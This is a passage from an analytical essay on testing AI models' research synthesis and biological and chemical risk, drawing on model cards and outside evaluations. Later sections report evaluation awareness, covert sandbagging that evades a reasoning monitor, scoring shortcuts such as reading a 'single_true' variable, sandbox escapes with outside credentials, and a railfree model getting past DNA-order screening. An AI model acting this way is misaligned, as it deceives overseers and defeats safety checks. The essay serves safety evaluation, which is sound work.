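These benchmarks test the step of reconciling conflicts the least. Laurent and colleagues told their question writers to make sure no other source contradicted the answer. That makes grading fairer, but it removes the disagreements that take up much of a real reviewer's time.

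The literature on Swanson's own discovery contains such a conflict. *Scientometric analysis and knowledge mapping of literature-based discovery (1986-2020)* (2020) states that Raynaud's disease lowers blood viscosity, while *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* links the syndrome to increased viscosity. If the first were right, the disease and fish oil would both lower viscosity, and Swanson's argument would fail. The first paper appears to attribute the effects of fish oil to the disease. A program that only counts which terms occur together would miss the conflict, since both sources connect Raynaud's with viscosity.

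A tester could build questions from disagreements that researchers have since resolved, and give the model only the earlier papers. A good answer would identify the difference in dose, method or patients that explains the disagreement. Weak answers average the conflicting results or favor the newer paper without giving a reason.

### Drawing the inference

Testing inference alone requires giving the model the papers. In *Reconstruction*, Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested models this way on 643 papers from machine learning and five natural-science and medical fields. For each paper, they gave models the titles and abstracts of the earlier works in its bibliography, with anonymous labels, and asked for five hypotheses. Other models then judged whether each hypothesis matched the hidden paper's idea.

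The seven models matched between 3.4 and 15.0 per cent of the time, depending on the model and field. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average, 13.3 per cent. Chen and colleagues then had the four strongest models produce 20 hypotheses for each paper, criticise and revise them, and choose the best five in a tournament. This extra inference compute and scaffolding raised the average to 36.0 per cent.

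The reading list is the hidden paper's own bibliography, compiled with the paper's idea already in mind, so it is a large clue that Swanson did not have. Chen and colleagues chose the four models by their results on the same papers, and the judges disagreed considerably about the tournament winners, with Claude and GPT more lenient than Kimi and GLM. The test is best suited to comparing models and scaffolds, and gives little indication of how often a model would make a discovery unaided.

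In a rare comparison with people, Zhang and colleagues gave models the experts' papers and asked them to arrange these into a tree of topics and subtopics. On ten surveys, human annotators scored 53.9 per cent for matching the experts' hierarchy. The models scored 28.2 per cent, barely above the 27.5 per cent for an arrangement with no hierarchy. Much of the gap came from a measure that penalises shallow trees, and the human lead shrank to 13.3 points when the trees compared were of equal depth. On a simpler measure of which papers belong together, models agreed with the experts more than the annotators agreed with each other. The human baseline therefore depends on which part of the work the tester scores.

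### Recognising a new conclusion

Models can misjudge whether a correct inference is new, as Mythos 5.2 did in Anthropic's exercise with expert teams. Incomplete searching makes this mistake more likely, because an agent that finds only a quarter of the relevant papers can easily miss the one that already contains its idea.

A tester can measure the skill by giving a model a mixture of published and unpublished conclusions, rewording the published ones in another field's vocabulary, and asking which are new. Asking a second language model to rate novelty takes less work but is unreliable. In *HindSight*, ideas that a model judge rated as more novel tended to do worse when checked against later publications. The judge gave high scores to ambitious, broadly worded ideas and could rate technical ideas that later proved right as incremental.

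### How a good score can mislead

Graders reward writing that sounds like good research, and *HindSight*'s result is one example of this wider problem. The same judges failed to distinguish ideas produced with a literature search from ideas produced without one. It helps to reduce each answer to its main conclusion and have the grader compare that conclusion with a specific answer agreed in advance.

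An agent may also find the answer online. In 119 of 504 TaxoBench runs, agents retrieved the survey whose bibliography they were supposed to reconstruct. Zhang and colleagues note that finding the survey doesn't directly raise the score, because it isn't one of its own references. However, an agent that opened the survey could still copy its bibliography. AstaBench avoids this by restricting search results to papers from before a fixed date.

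A date limit on searching cannot remove what the model learned in training. Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's would be a useless test today, because any modern model has probably read about it. *RATIO* (2026), which tests searches for research ideas, reports that pilot scores were substantially higher when the test set ignored publication dates. This is consistent with the models having already seen the texts.

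*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a small open-weight model had to say which of two candidate explanations was the real reinterpretation in episodes such as Einstein's reworking of Lorentz's physics. The model was right 87 per cent of the time with the names visible, but only 48 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing, when the testers replaced them. Accuracy on relativity stayed at 100 per cent because its algebra is recognisable even when the symbols are renamed.

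Memorisation may not explain the whole fall. Accuracy also fell, from 83 to 25 per cent, on the two of the five episodes that were artificial controls, where the model had no history to recall. Meaningful names probably help a model reason as well as remember, so a tester who anonymises everything could make the questions harder and mistake the lower score for proof of memorisation.

Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date isn't reliable either, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). Some researchers instead train models only on old text. Talkie, one of the largest, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English texts published before 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) finds that little later knowledge leaks into such models, at most 0.9 per cent of the events it checked. But even the largest recall only a modest fraction of the events before their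 cut-off, so they can't substitute for a frontier model.

The practical solution is to test models on papers published after their training ended. Chen and colleagues' tournament scored 36.0 per cent overall and 31.1 per cent on the 236 papers that became public after the latest knowledge cut-off of any model they tested, so memory is unlikely to explain most of the overall score. Testers can also ask the model about the hidden papers beforehand to check whether it recalls them. *IdeaScientist* (2026) asked each of five models about ten papers and found no reliable recall, though it acknowledges that this doesn't prove the models had never seen them.

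### A worked example with four arms

A developer can measure how well a model finds papers separately from how well it reasons about them by asking it the same questions under four conditions. All papers and numbers in the following example are invented.

A museum wants to know where it can safely store silver. One paper reports that when humidity is above 60 per cent, a wool lining releases sulphur gases, which tarnish silver. A building survey records 70 per cent humidity in the east storeroom every summer. Another paper found no tarnishing with the same lining but tested it at 40 per cent humidity. The correct conclusion, which no source states, is that silver in this lining will tarnish in the east storeroom in summer.

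The developer writes 420 questions like this from papers published after the models' training ended, and experts agree on the answers. In the first arm, a person enters each question into a search engine and looks for a page that states the answer. They find one for 20 questions, so the developer drops those. Three model arms then answer the remaining 400:

| Arm | Old model | New model A | New model B |
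|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Model without search | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Model with search | 30% | 42% | 42% |
| Model given the right papers | 50% | 50% | 74% |

The new models look identical when they can search. In the last row, where the models are given the papers, model B is much better at inference than the old model, but model A is no better. Model A's improvement with search must therefore come from finding the papers.

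A simple formula estimates how often each model finds what it needs. Let *r* be the share of questions for which it finds all the right papers. Assume that it then does as well as if the developer had supplied them, and that otherwise it does no better than without search. This gives

with search = *r* × given papers + (1 − *r*) × without search

and therefore

*r* = (with search − without search) / (given papers − without search)

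For the old model, *r* is (30 − 10) / (50 − 10), or 50 per cent. It is 80 per cent for model A and still 50 per cent for model B.

The difference affects how much each model would gain from better search. If the developer gave model B a better search tool and *r* rose to 80 per cent, its score with search would rise from 42 to about 61 per cent without any change to the weights. Model A would gain much less, since even perfect retrieval would raise its score only to 50 per cent.

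The arm without search shows how well the model can score from memory and lucky guesses. If it had scored 45 per cent, the model would hardly have needed the papers to answer the questions, and the developer would have to write better ones. A rise from 30 to 42 per cent is unlikely to be chance with 400 questions, but it could be with 100.

The developer should compare the estimate of *r* with the record of what each model opened. Suppose the record shows that model B found all the papers for 65 per cent of the questions. The formula would predict a score of about 52 per cent, 10 points more than model B achieved. Model B would have lost those points after the search, perhaps because it trusted a manufacturer's claim that the lining was safe, or didn't notice that the reassuring study used drier air. Adding pages like the manufacturer's to the supplied papers in a further run would show whether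 poor judgment of sources was the cause.

The table still doesn't show whether 74 per cent is good by human standards. A few museum conservators could work from the same papers under a time limit to provide a comparison.

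## Testing whether merged findings would help someone cause harm

Swanson found a possible treatment by combining papers that nobody had read together. Someone could use the same method to get a dangerous result from harmless sources, so research synthesis matters for safety as well as usefulness.

Burglary is again a safe example. A family posts a photograph showing that they will be abroad until Sunday. An estate agent's old listing includes a floor plan of the house, and a neighbour has complained online that its alarm has been broken for weeks. Few people would object to a search engine finding any one of these pages, but a burglar who had all three would know when to come and where to go once inside.

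OpenAI described this problem in the privacy section of its deep research card. A person's address, interests and family connections may reveal little separately, but a product that gathers them can give an "unexpectedly comprehensive view" of that person's life. OpenAI used 255 prompts to test whether deep research followed its rules on personal data. The released version followed them on 96 per cent of the handwritten prompts and 98 per cent of the synthetic ones, compared with 69 and 78 per cent for a version without the protections. The test didn't measure how complete a profile the product could build for someone who got past the rules.

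A safeguard that checks one request or one web page at a time can miss this kind of harm, because no single request or page is objectionable. A test that scores facts separately has the same weakness, so the tester has to grade the combined answer and compare it with what each source already contained.

This testing matters most in biology and chemistry. Researchers in both fields publish an enormous amount, nearly all of it for good purposes, and a biological or chemical weapon could kill a great many people.

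### Known weapons and novel ones

The three companies' thresholds differ mainly in whether the weapon already exists and who is trying to make it.

| Threshold | What the model could do | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI High** | Meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat | Practical skill |
| **OpenAI Critical** | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or do all the work itself through connected equipment | Research synthesis and judgment; automation for the second route |
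| **Anthropic CB-1** | Significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain known weapons and use them | Practical skill |
| **Anthropic CB-2** | Replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team needs for a novel weapon | Research synthesis and judgment |
| **Google uplift level 1** | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Mostly practical skill |
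| **Google tracked level** | Give a lower degree of help than uplift level 1 | Mostly practical skill |

The science behind a known weapon already exists. A model that combines sources well could save a novice time gathering it, but the novice would still have to do the laboratory work and notice when something had gone wrong, so tests for High and CB-1 concentrate on troubleshooting and hands-on knowledge.

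A well-resourced team already has people who can do laboratory work, but it lacks a workable idea for a novel weapon. No single paper contains one, so the team would have to combine findings from several fields and judge which of many possible combinations was feasible. Research synthesis therefore matters far more for CB-2 and for the first part of Critical.

More releases now depend on these higher thresholds. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis, Anthropic already treats several of its models as having reached CB-1, so the open question for each new model is whether it has reached CB-2.

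### Question sets

The easiest tests to run are sets of questions with known answers. OpenAI tested deep research on several of these in February 2025 and compared some of the scores with those of human experts.

| Test | Deep research | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (350 questions) | 55%; 62% without the final safety training | 40% on average |
| Mistakes planted in laboratory protocols (108 questions) | 28% | 42% for the median expert; 54% for the experts' consensus |
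| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 68% and 72% in two settings | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile; 80% for the consensus |

Deep research beat the average expert in virology but fell well short of the median expert on protocols. If the model card had given only one of these results, the virology result would have made the product look much more dangerous, and the protocol result would have been too reassuring.

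The format of the questions also affects the human score. In OpenAI's version of the virology test, which has one correct choice per question, the average expert scored 40 per cent. *Section 2*, a summary of part of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives an expert baseline of 22.1 per cent for a multimodal virology test. The lower figure is probably due to a stricter answer format, so readers shouldn't compare the models' scores across the two cards.

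Question sets can rarely rule out a danger any more, because on some of them the best models outscore every expert who has taken the test. They also mostly test one step at a time, and a model can do well on each part of a problem but still fail to produce a working solution. For example, Mythos Preview could meet either of two requirements in a DNA-design test but could not reliably meet both at once. Separate scores would not have shown that failure.

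### Tests with web access

Giving the model a browser makes a test more realistic, since a real attacker would have one, but the model may then look up the answers. OpenAI found a lot of this contamination when its deep research model attempted hacking exercises whose solutions were online.

With browsing, OpenAI's deep research solved 56.8 per cent of the university-level exercises per attempt. This fell to 39 per cent after OpenAI excluded attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions. At professional level, the figure fell from 29.6 to 17.7 per cent. These adjusted scores were within the margin of error of the scores without browsing, so browsing had helped mainly by letting the model find hints or solutions.

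Contamination can also change how a model compares with human experts. OpenAI first reported that its o3 model with browsing scored 43 per cent on the protocol questions, just above the median expert's 42. After further work to remove contamination, it reported a lower score, below the median expert's.

A test of research synthesis should allow browsing, as long as the combined answer appears nowhere online. OpenAI's virology and practical-knowledge questions were unpublished, so the model could look up background information but not the answer key.

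Browsing raised most of the biology scores only slightly. Deep research gained 1 percentage point on the protocol questions, 3 on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge and 4 on practical knowledge. These small gains are weak evidence that web access adds little danger, because most of the questions concern one fact or one protocol and barely test what deep research could do with a problem that needed ten papers.

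### Why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High

OpenAI rated deep research Medium for biological and chemical risk, but warned that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Five months later it released ChatGPT agent, which combined deep research with a browser that could click through websites, a terminal for running code, and access to users' files in services such as Google Drive.

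OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that the company treated the launch as High and turned on the corresponding safeguards, although it had no definitive proof that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The question sets alone would hardly have justified the decision, since the agent did no better than earlier models in virology and remained below the median expert on protocols.

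OpenAI's stated reason was that its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that several small gains could together take a model across it even if none looked important alone. The reasoning is sound, and Google guards against the same problem by comparing each upgrade with the last fully assessed version.

The strongest evidence about research synthesis came from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Eight of its staff tested a version of the agent without refusal training. They found it about as capable as o3 on tasks that needed few sources and better on tasks that required finding and analysing several. They thought this gave the agent some qualitatively new abilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious user.

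Part of that finding rests on ten hard biology questions that required a thorough literature search. Some answers were in a single publication, and others had to be assembled from a specific set of papers. The agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. If o3 had a 15 per cent chance on each question, it would get at least four right about one time in twenty, so the agent's higher score is unlikely to be luck.

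But SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong. A different model of equal ability would tend to do better than o3 on such a set because it would have different weak spots. The result is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure how much better the agent was.

Product changes made another comparison unreliable. While SecureBio was testing laboratory knowledge, the agent began answering after a single reasoning step, usually about 15 seconds long, instead of doing a long search. Its scores dropped below o3's. If the testers had looked only at the scores, they could have mistaken a fault in the product for a lack of ability.

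Two SecureBio virologists also questioned the agent for about ten hours. Its citations were more accurate than those of earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to find. The virologists could combine several requests and get background, experimental design and practical help in a single interaction, which a set of separate questions would not have revealed.

OpenAI then asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with the agent. They thought it could cut days of research to minutes, and that graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields would benefit most. But it gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

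Experts from Signature Science, a national-security company, examined both products for novel threats. They tested deep research on 31 scenarios and found it better than the older o1 at connecting distant sources and applying ideas in new ways, but none of its answers was both novel and technically feasible. ChatGPT agent could synthesise the published literature effectively, but they found no significant uplift beyond existing resources. These results support a High rating much better than a Critical one.

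### An outside test of GPT-5.6 Sol

The following year, SecureBio tested a much stronger model, released by OpenAI in June 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filters turned off. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers both the version meant for launch and a "railfree" version that had not been trained to refuse.

The launch version scored higher than any human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. The largest gain was on World-Class Bio, a set of questions that only a handful of specialists can answer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68 per cent, about 9 points more than GPT-5.5. The ten literature-search questions SecureBio had used for ChatGPT agent were a small, selected part of the same benchmark.

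SecureBio also gave the model longer tasks. In one, the model had to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper that described it, and on average it recovered 82 per cent of the original tool's performance. In another, it designed proteins but refused the highest-level planning steps, so the score doesn't show how well it could have planned.

The most worrying result was that, in the large majority of attempts, the railfree version found a way past one commercial program that screens orders to DNA suppliers. The method was already known, and SecureBio considered it inconvenient for a malicious person to carry out. The result is evidence that the model can find and apply dangerous knowledge, but not that it can invent a new threat. The launch version refused the task.

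SecureBio's biologists found that the model gave experts meaningful help with dual-use work, but the experts still had to supply judgment and perspective. That limit matters a great deal for CB-2, because novel ideas are useful only to someone who can tell which ones will work.

After the limited release, SecureBio tested the safeguards with BioTIER, a set of benign, dual-use and high-risk prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66 per cent of the high-risk prompts, while the best systems refuse over 90 per cent. It answered 99 per cent of the benign prompts, as it should, but this means that someone who can split a dangerous question into benign ones will probably get answers. A refusal test should therefore include sequences of harmless requests that lead to a harmful result.

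Anthropic takes a blunter approach with Claude Fable 5.2. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), its safeguards block most biology research tasks and pass the user's request to an older model. This makes it harder to assemble a dangerous answer from harmless questions, but it also blocks scientists doing legitimate work. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 40 per cent fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1, and it says the safeguards are equally robust.

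### Expert teams with Claude Mythos 5.2

An exercise with expert teams comes closer to the situation CB-2 describes. Anthropic ran one for Claude Mythos 5.2 (released in November 2026), with 16 participants in each of two scenarios. One scenario involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other involved rare-earth metals. Both appear to be harmless stand-ins for more dangerous work.

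The participants had 16 hours to produce a report with the model's help. Mowshowitz quotes the main results from Anthropic's card:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Estimated time to reproduce the reports without the model | 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Participants who thought the task impossible in 16 hours without the model | 13 of 16 (bacteriophages) and 14 of 16 (rare earths) |
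| Highest feasibility score for any report so far | 3 out of 10 |

Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 supported computational analysis well but was poor at judging novelty, relevance and which technical details mattered. Teams also had significant trouble with the product and its tools, which may have lowered their results. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2.

With an eight-hour working day, 15 days is 120 hours, so the teams, which had 16 hours, worked about 7.5 times as fast as they would have without the model. For Opus 5.5, the figure would be about 4.2 if its teams also had 16 hours.

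However, the 15 days is the graders' estimate, and no team tried to do the work without the model. The graders were estimating how long it would take to reproduce the reports, none of which scored above 3 for feasibility. A model can save people two weeks of work on a plan that is unlikely to succeed, and a long report full of plausible analysis might take more time to reproduce than a short one containing a good idea.

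The feasibility score has the opposite problem, because it may be less reassuring than it sounds. If expert teams with three weeks and no model also scored 3, the task might be too hard for anyone in the time allowed. If those teams usually scored 7, a score of 3 would be strong evidence that the model could not replace their judgment. Without that comparison, the exercise supports Anthropic's conclusion but doesn't show how close the model came to the threshold.

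The outside review of Mythos 5.1 agreed that the earlier model probably fell short of CB-2, but raised the concern that fewer than ten experts might have taken part in the evaluations on which Anthropic mainly relied. Only three had assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. The newer exercise had thirty-two participants, which is an improvement, but the quality of the result still depends on who graded their reports.

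Mowshowitz worries that this method won't give warning before somebody works around the models' weaknesses. For instance, a team could pair a model that generates many ideas with a specialist who is good at rejecting bad ones. Testers should try such combinations, because a well-resourced attacker would.

### Controlled trials

In a controlled trial, researchers assign comparable people to work with or without a model and measure what each group achieves. This can show how much difference the model makes, which none of the earlier methods can do reliably.

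Some trials assess only a written plan. In a virology trial for Claude Mythos Preview, participants using the model made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In another trial, based on a catastrophic scenario, the graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model.

The average with the older Opus 4.5 was 5.6 errors, one fewer than with its successor, Opus 4.6. Either Opus 4.6 was worse at this kind of help, or chance differences between groups can move the average by about one error. The drop in errors with Mythos Preview is larger than that, so it is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

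Hong and colleagues ran a more realistic test by putting 153 novices in a laboratory, some with access to mid-2025 language models and others with only the internet. In results published in February 2026, 5.2 per cent of those with models completed the whole series of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without.

If the groups were almost equal in size, those percentages represent four and five people. One more success in the model group would have erased nearly all of the difference. Hong and colleagues estimated that models made people about 1.4 times as successful on a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes anything from a moderate loss to more than a doubling.

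A much larger trial would be needed to settle the question. It would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. Modest gains on single tasks could also compound. Someone with a 30 per cent chance of completing each of three independent steps completes all three about 2.7 per cent of the time. Multiplying each chance by 1.4 raises this to about 7.4 per cent.

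The null result is even less informative about today's models, because developers have released several stronger generations since mid-2025. Models tested in a slow trial may be out of date before the researchers finish analysing the results. The trial also tested whether novices could carry out laboratory work, so it provides almost no evidence about whether an expert team could use a model to find a dangerous new idea.

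Hong and colleagues' trial is still useful evidence that a high score on a question set can exaggerate how much a model helps an inexperienced person. In July 2025 OpenAI reported that every model it tested, including the older GPT-4o, scored above the average human baseline in virology troubleshooting. In the trial, novices with models from about the same time completed no more of the laboratory work than novices without them.

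### What a sound measure needs

A developer could improve on the Mythos 5.2 exercise without testing anything dangerous. It could recruit 30 expert teams and give each team 16 hours to solve a harmless problem that can be solved only by combining papers from different fields. Ten teams would use a search engine, ten would use the previous model and ten would use the new one.

Specialists then score the finished plans for feasibility without knowing which tools each team used. They also score the main sources separately. If the best source scores 1 out of 10 and a plan that combines the sources scores 6, most of the plan's value came from combining them. If the best source already scores 6, the model may have done little more than find it.

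To measure time saved, the developer lets the search-only teams continue until their plans reach the same quality as those of the teams with the new model. The calculation is

speed-up = hours needed without the model / hours needed with it, at equal quality

Suppose the new-model teams score 3 for feasibility after 16 hours and the search-only teams reach 3 after 32, a speed-up of 2. Graders might estimate that reproducing one of the model's long reports would take 120 hours, which would give a speed-up of 7.5. The lower number is a better guide to danger because it leaves out work that did not improve the plan.

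The groups also need comparable resources. In an automated RNA-design test for Mythos 5.1, people had two to three hours, while the model had a budget of one million tokens, worth about $50. The outside reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, and recommended giving the model more or showing how its score changed with extra compute.

For a danger this severe, one workable plan can matter more than the average score, and ten teams per group may be too few to rule out a rare success. If the model gives each team a 10 per cent chance of producing a workable plan, there is a 35 per cent chance that all ten will fail. Bringing this below 5 per cent takes 29 teams.

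Finally, the developer should fix the threshold before it sees the results. In this example, it could treat the model as having reached CB-2 if two teams with the new model score at least 6 for feasibility and no search-only team does. It could also set a lower threshold, such as one score of 5, for running a larger trial.

### The missing trigger for CB-2

Mowshowitz's complaint about undefined triggers applies to the expert exercise, and OpenAI gives no trigger score for its Critical level either. Without a defined trigger, a company can judge each improvement modest and proceed. The estimated time saving rose from 8.4 working days to 15 between two Anthropic models, and nothing in the card indicates whether a saving of 30 days would be too much.

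Caution about a fixed score is reasonable. No single number can show whether a plan for a novel weapon would work, and experts may notice something important that the grading scheme left out. A company under pressure could also train a model to score just below the threshold. Publishing exactly which ability the model lacks might help an attacker decide what expertise to hire.

These are good arguments for keeping some discretion, but the company can still define the trigger. A rule can combine feasibility, time saved and several experts' opinions, and it can let the company act on a lower score if something unexpected appears. Anthropic could give any sensitive details to an outside reviewer before the exercise and publish a general version. It already compares some results with fixed benchmarks. For example, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks, both above the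 benchmark of 0.80.

For its next model, Anthropic could announce beforehand that two reports scoring above 5 for feasibility would count as reaching CB-2 unless an outside panel found a specific fault in the grading. If that threshold turned out to be badly chosen, Anthropic could change it for the following model and explain why, and readers would see the change.

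## Checking that the results can be believed

A trigger fixed in advance is useless if the score it applies to is wrong. The model may recognise the test, underperform on purpose, refuse questions it could answer, or exploit a flaw in the scoring. Testers may run the wrong version of the model or make too few attempts. Most of these faults make a model look safer than it is, though exploiting the scoring usually makes it look more capable than it is.

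### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model may behave better in tests than in ordinary use. Sometimes the model's chain of thought includes a remark that it may be in a test. Researchers can also look for signs of evaluation awareness in the model's internal activity.

OpenAI measured the first kind in GPT-6 Astra by replaying 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with simulated tools. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, looked for it in six invented scenarios. Anthropic measured the second kind in audits of its own models.

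| Model | Measure | Rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Voiced awareness in OpenAI's replayed tasks | 9.6% | 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6 Astra | Voiced awareness in Apollo's scenarios, extra-high effort | 41.1% | 27.7% for GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same, maximum effort | 50.6% | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Internal signs that awareness shaped a choice | 36% | 32% for Claude Opus 5 |
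| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same | 43% | 35% for Claude Mythos 5.1 |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rates are not comparable. As cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic scores each transcript from 1 to 10 and counts only scores of 6 or more, which require a link between the model's suspicion and something it did. The 43 per cent therefore leaves out cases where Mythos 5.2 suspected a test but the suspicion had no visible effect.

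cheema objects that Anthropic gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. The direction matters because a suspicious model could become more careful, or it could decide that nothing is real and become more reckless. Without that information, readers don't know whether to adjust the safety results up or down.

OpenAI also found more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz reports that awareness is much higher in Gemini 4 Argon and that the evidence on whether it changes the results is mixed.

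The simplest check is to set aside the runs in which a model said it suspected a test and see whether the result changes. Across all the replayed tasks, Astra had 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model had voiced this suspicion, the figure was about 57 per cent. Voiced suspicion therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though suspicion that the models didn't voice still could.

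A stronger check is to suppress the model's awareness of being tested and run the test again. Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had voiced suspicion in about 13 per cent of tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes how researchers found internal patterns associated with fake or suspicious content and turned them down. The model then voiced less suspicion and, in some cases, misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its good results. This method measures the effect directly, but it can leave undiscovered patterns active and may disturb other parts of the model's thinking.

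Testers can also make the test more realistic. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of runs, one real and one simulated with Astra, and asked which was real. Sol chose the simulated run 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The simulation is good, though Astra may detect clues that Sol misses.

Comparing models can help show whether test awareness explains a result when a model card doesn't measure that awareness directly. Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment), most of which a model could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Greater test awareness is unlikely to account for most of this fall, although the evidence on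 awareness comes from separate audits. Opus 5.5 had almost the same awareness rate as Mythos 5.1 in those audits, but used outside credentials or files in only 3.3 per cent of the sandbox scenarios.

### Underperforming on purpose

Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is harder to detect. A model could get some questions wrong on a weapons test to avoid restrictions, and its score would look like that of a less capable model.

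OpenAI tested whether its models could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without being caught. It told them to do badly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. A second model then read the chain of thought for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, this monitor still caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. On a software test, it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

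The experiment shows that Astra can hide underperformance when told to, not that it chooses to. When OpenAI told Astra only that someone was monitoring its reasoning, the monitor caught about as many of its errors as when Astra didn't know about the monitoring. But an innocent-looking chain of thought is no longer good evidence that Astra tried its best.

Astra also needs to write down less of its reasoning. AISI estimated that, without any written working, Astra can solve half of the competition mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while Sol can solve half of those that take a person 3.6 minutes. AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. The ability seems to have a limit. When OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve problems that needed long reasoning, a monitor with access to everything always noticed, but Astra doesn't need long reasoning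 to get a multiple-choice question wrong.

Testers therefore need checks that don't rely on the chain of thought. They can compare the model's scores on a dangerous subject and a harmless one of similar difficulty. An unexplained gap is suspicious, but a model that underperformed equally on both would pass. They can also train the model briefly on some of the questions and test it on the rest. If the score rises more than such brief training could explain, the model probably had the ability already. If the score stays low, the ability may be missing, or the training may have failed to bring it out.

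In his review of the GPT-6.2 Astra model card, Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's biology tests found very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur Research, an outside tester, found large improvements. He suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra underperformed because it sensed that it was being evaluated and was less inclined to do well. That is possible, but the results could also differ because the tests measure different skills. Running both sets of tests on the same version of the model, without refusal training, would rule out some of the other explanations.

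### Refusals, shortcuts and the wrong version

A model that refuses a question usually gets no credit for it, even if it could have answered correctly. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.3 per cent (38 correct answers). When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score rose to 90 per cent (54 answers). The alert threshold was 80 per cent, so Astra crossed it only under the second scoring method.

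SecureBio leaves out refused questions. Astra would have scored 86 per cent by that method, with 38 of 44 correct. This is a fair estimate if the refused questions were no harder than the others, while OpenAI's figure is an upper limit.

An upper limit can also create a false jump, because the adjusted score rises each time the model refuses another question it would have got wrong. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the very large rises in score to safety training. For its tests of the Critical biological threshold, OpenAI also used a version trained to be helpful without refusing. This version was slightly better than the ordinary one at predicting which coronaviruses can enter cells, but worse at predicting protein function. OpenAI sensibly reported the ordinary version's higher score for protein function, since training a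 model not to refuse may also change its abilities.

A model that cheats gets a higher score without using the ability the test is meant to measure. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, exactly one of five candidates was correct, but the test wasn't meant to reveal that. Some unfinished versions of Astra inferred it from a variable name in the test software that contained "single_true". In a hacking test, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different known flaw and exploited that instead.

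OpenAI found both problems by examining what the model did, and could not have found them from the scores alone. A second model can check every success for shortcuts, as OpenAI does on ExploitGym, but it may miss a shortcut that the scoring software also missed. Evaluators also make ordinary mistakes. OpenAI set up Astra's health test incorrectly and corrected the scores 19 days after release.

A checkpoint mismatch occurs when the developer releases a different version of the model from the one tested. METR, for example, tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger than the released one. Testing a stronger version is a cautious way to assess what the model can do, but it is much less reassuring about honesty or obedience, because later training can change a model's behaviour without making it more capable.

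Outside testers often have to work on an unfinished model, since waiting for the final one would delay the release. The developer can repeat a few of their tests on the final version and publish both sets of scores. Similar scores make a large general change unlikely, but they can't rule out a change in a skill those tests don't cover. The older model in a comparison may have changed as well. OpenAI warns that its scores for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it launched.

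### Too few attempts

Suppose a model fails all 20 attempts at a dangerous task. Its measured success rate is zero, but its true rate may be higher. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^20. Setting this chance at 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the result still allows at 95 per cent confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The testers can conclude only that the true success rate is probably below 14 per cent. At 14 per cent, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

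| Attempts, all failed | Highest rate still allowed |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

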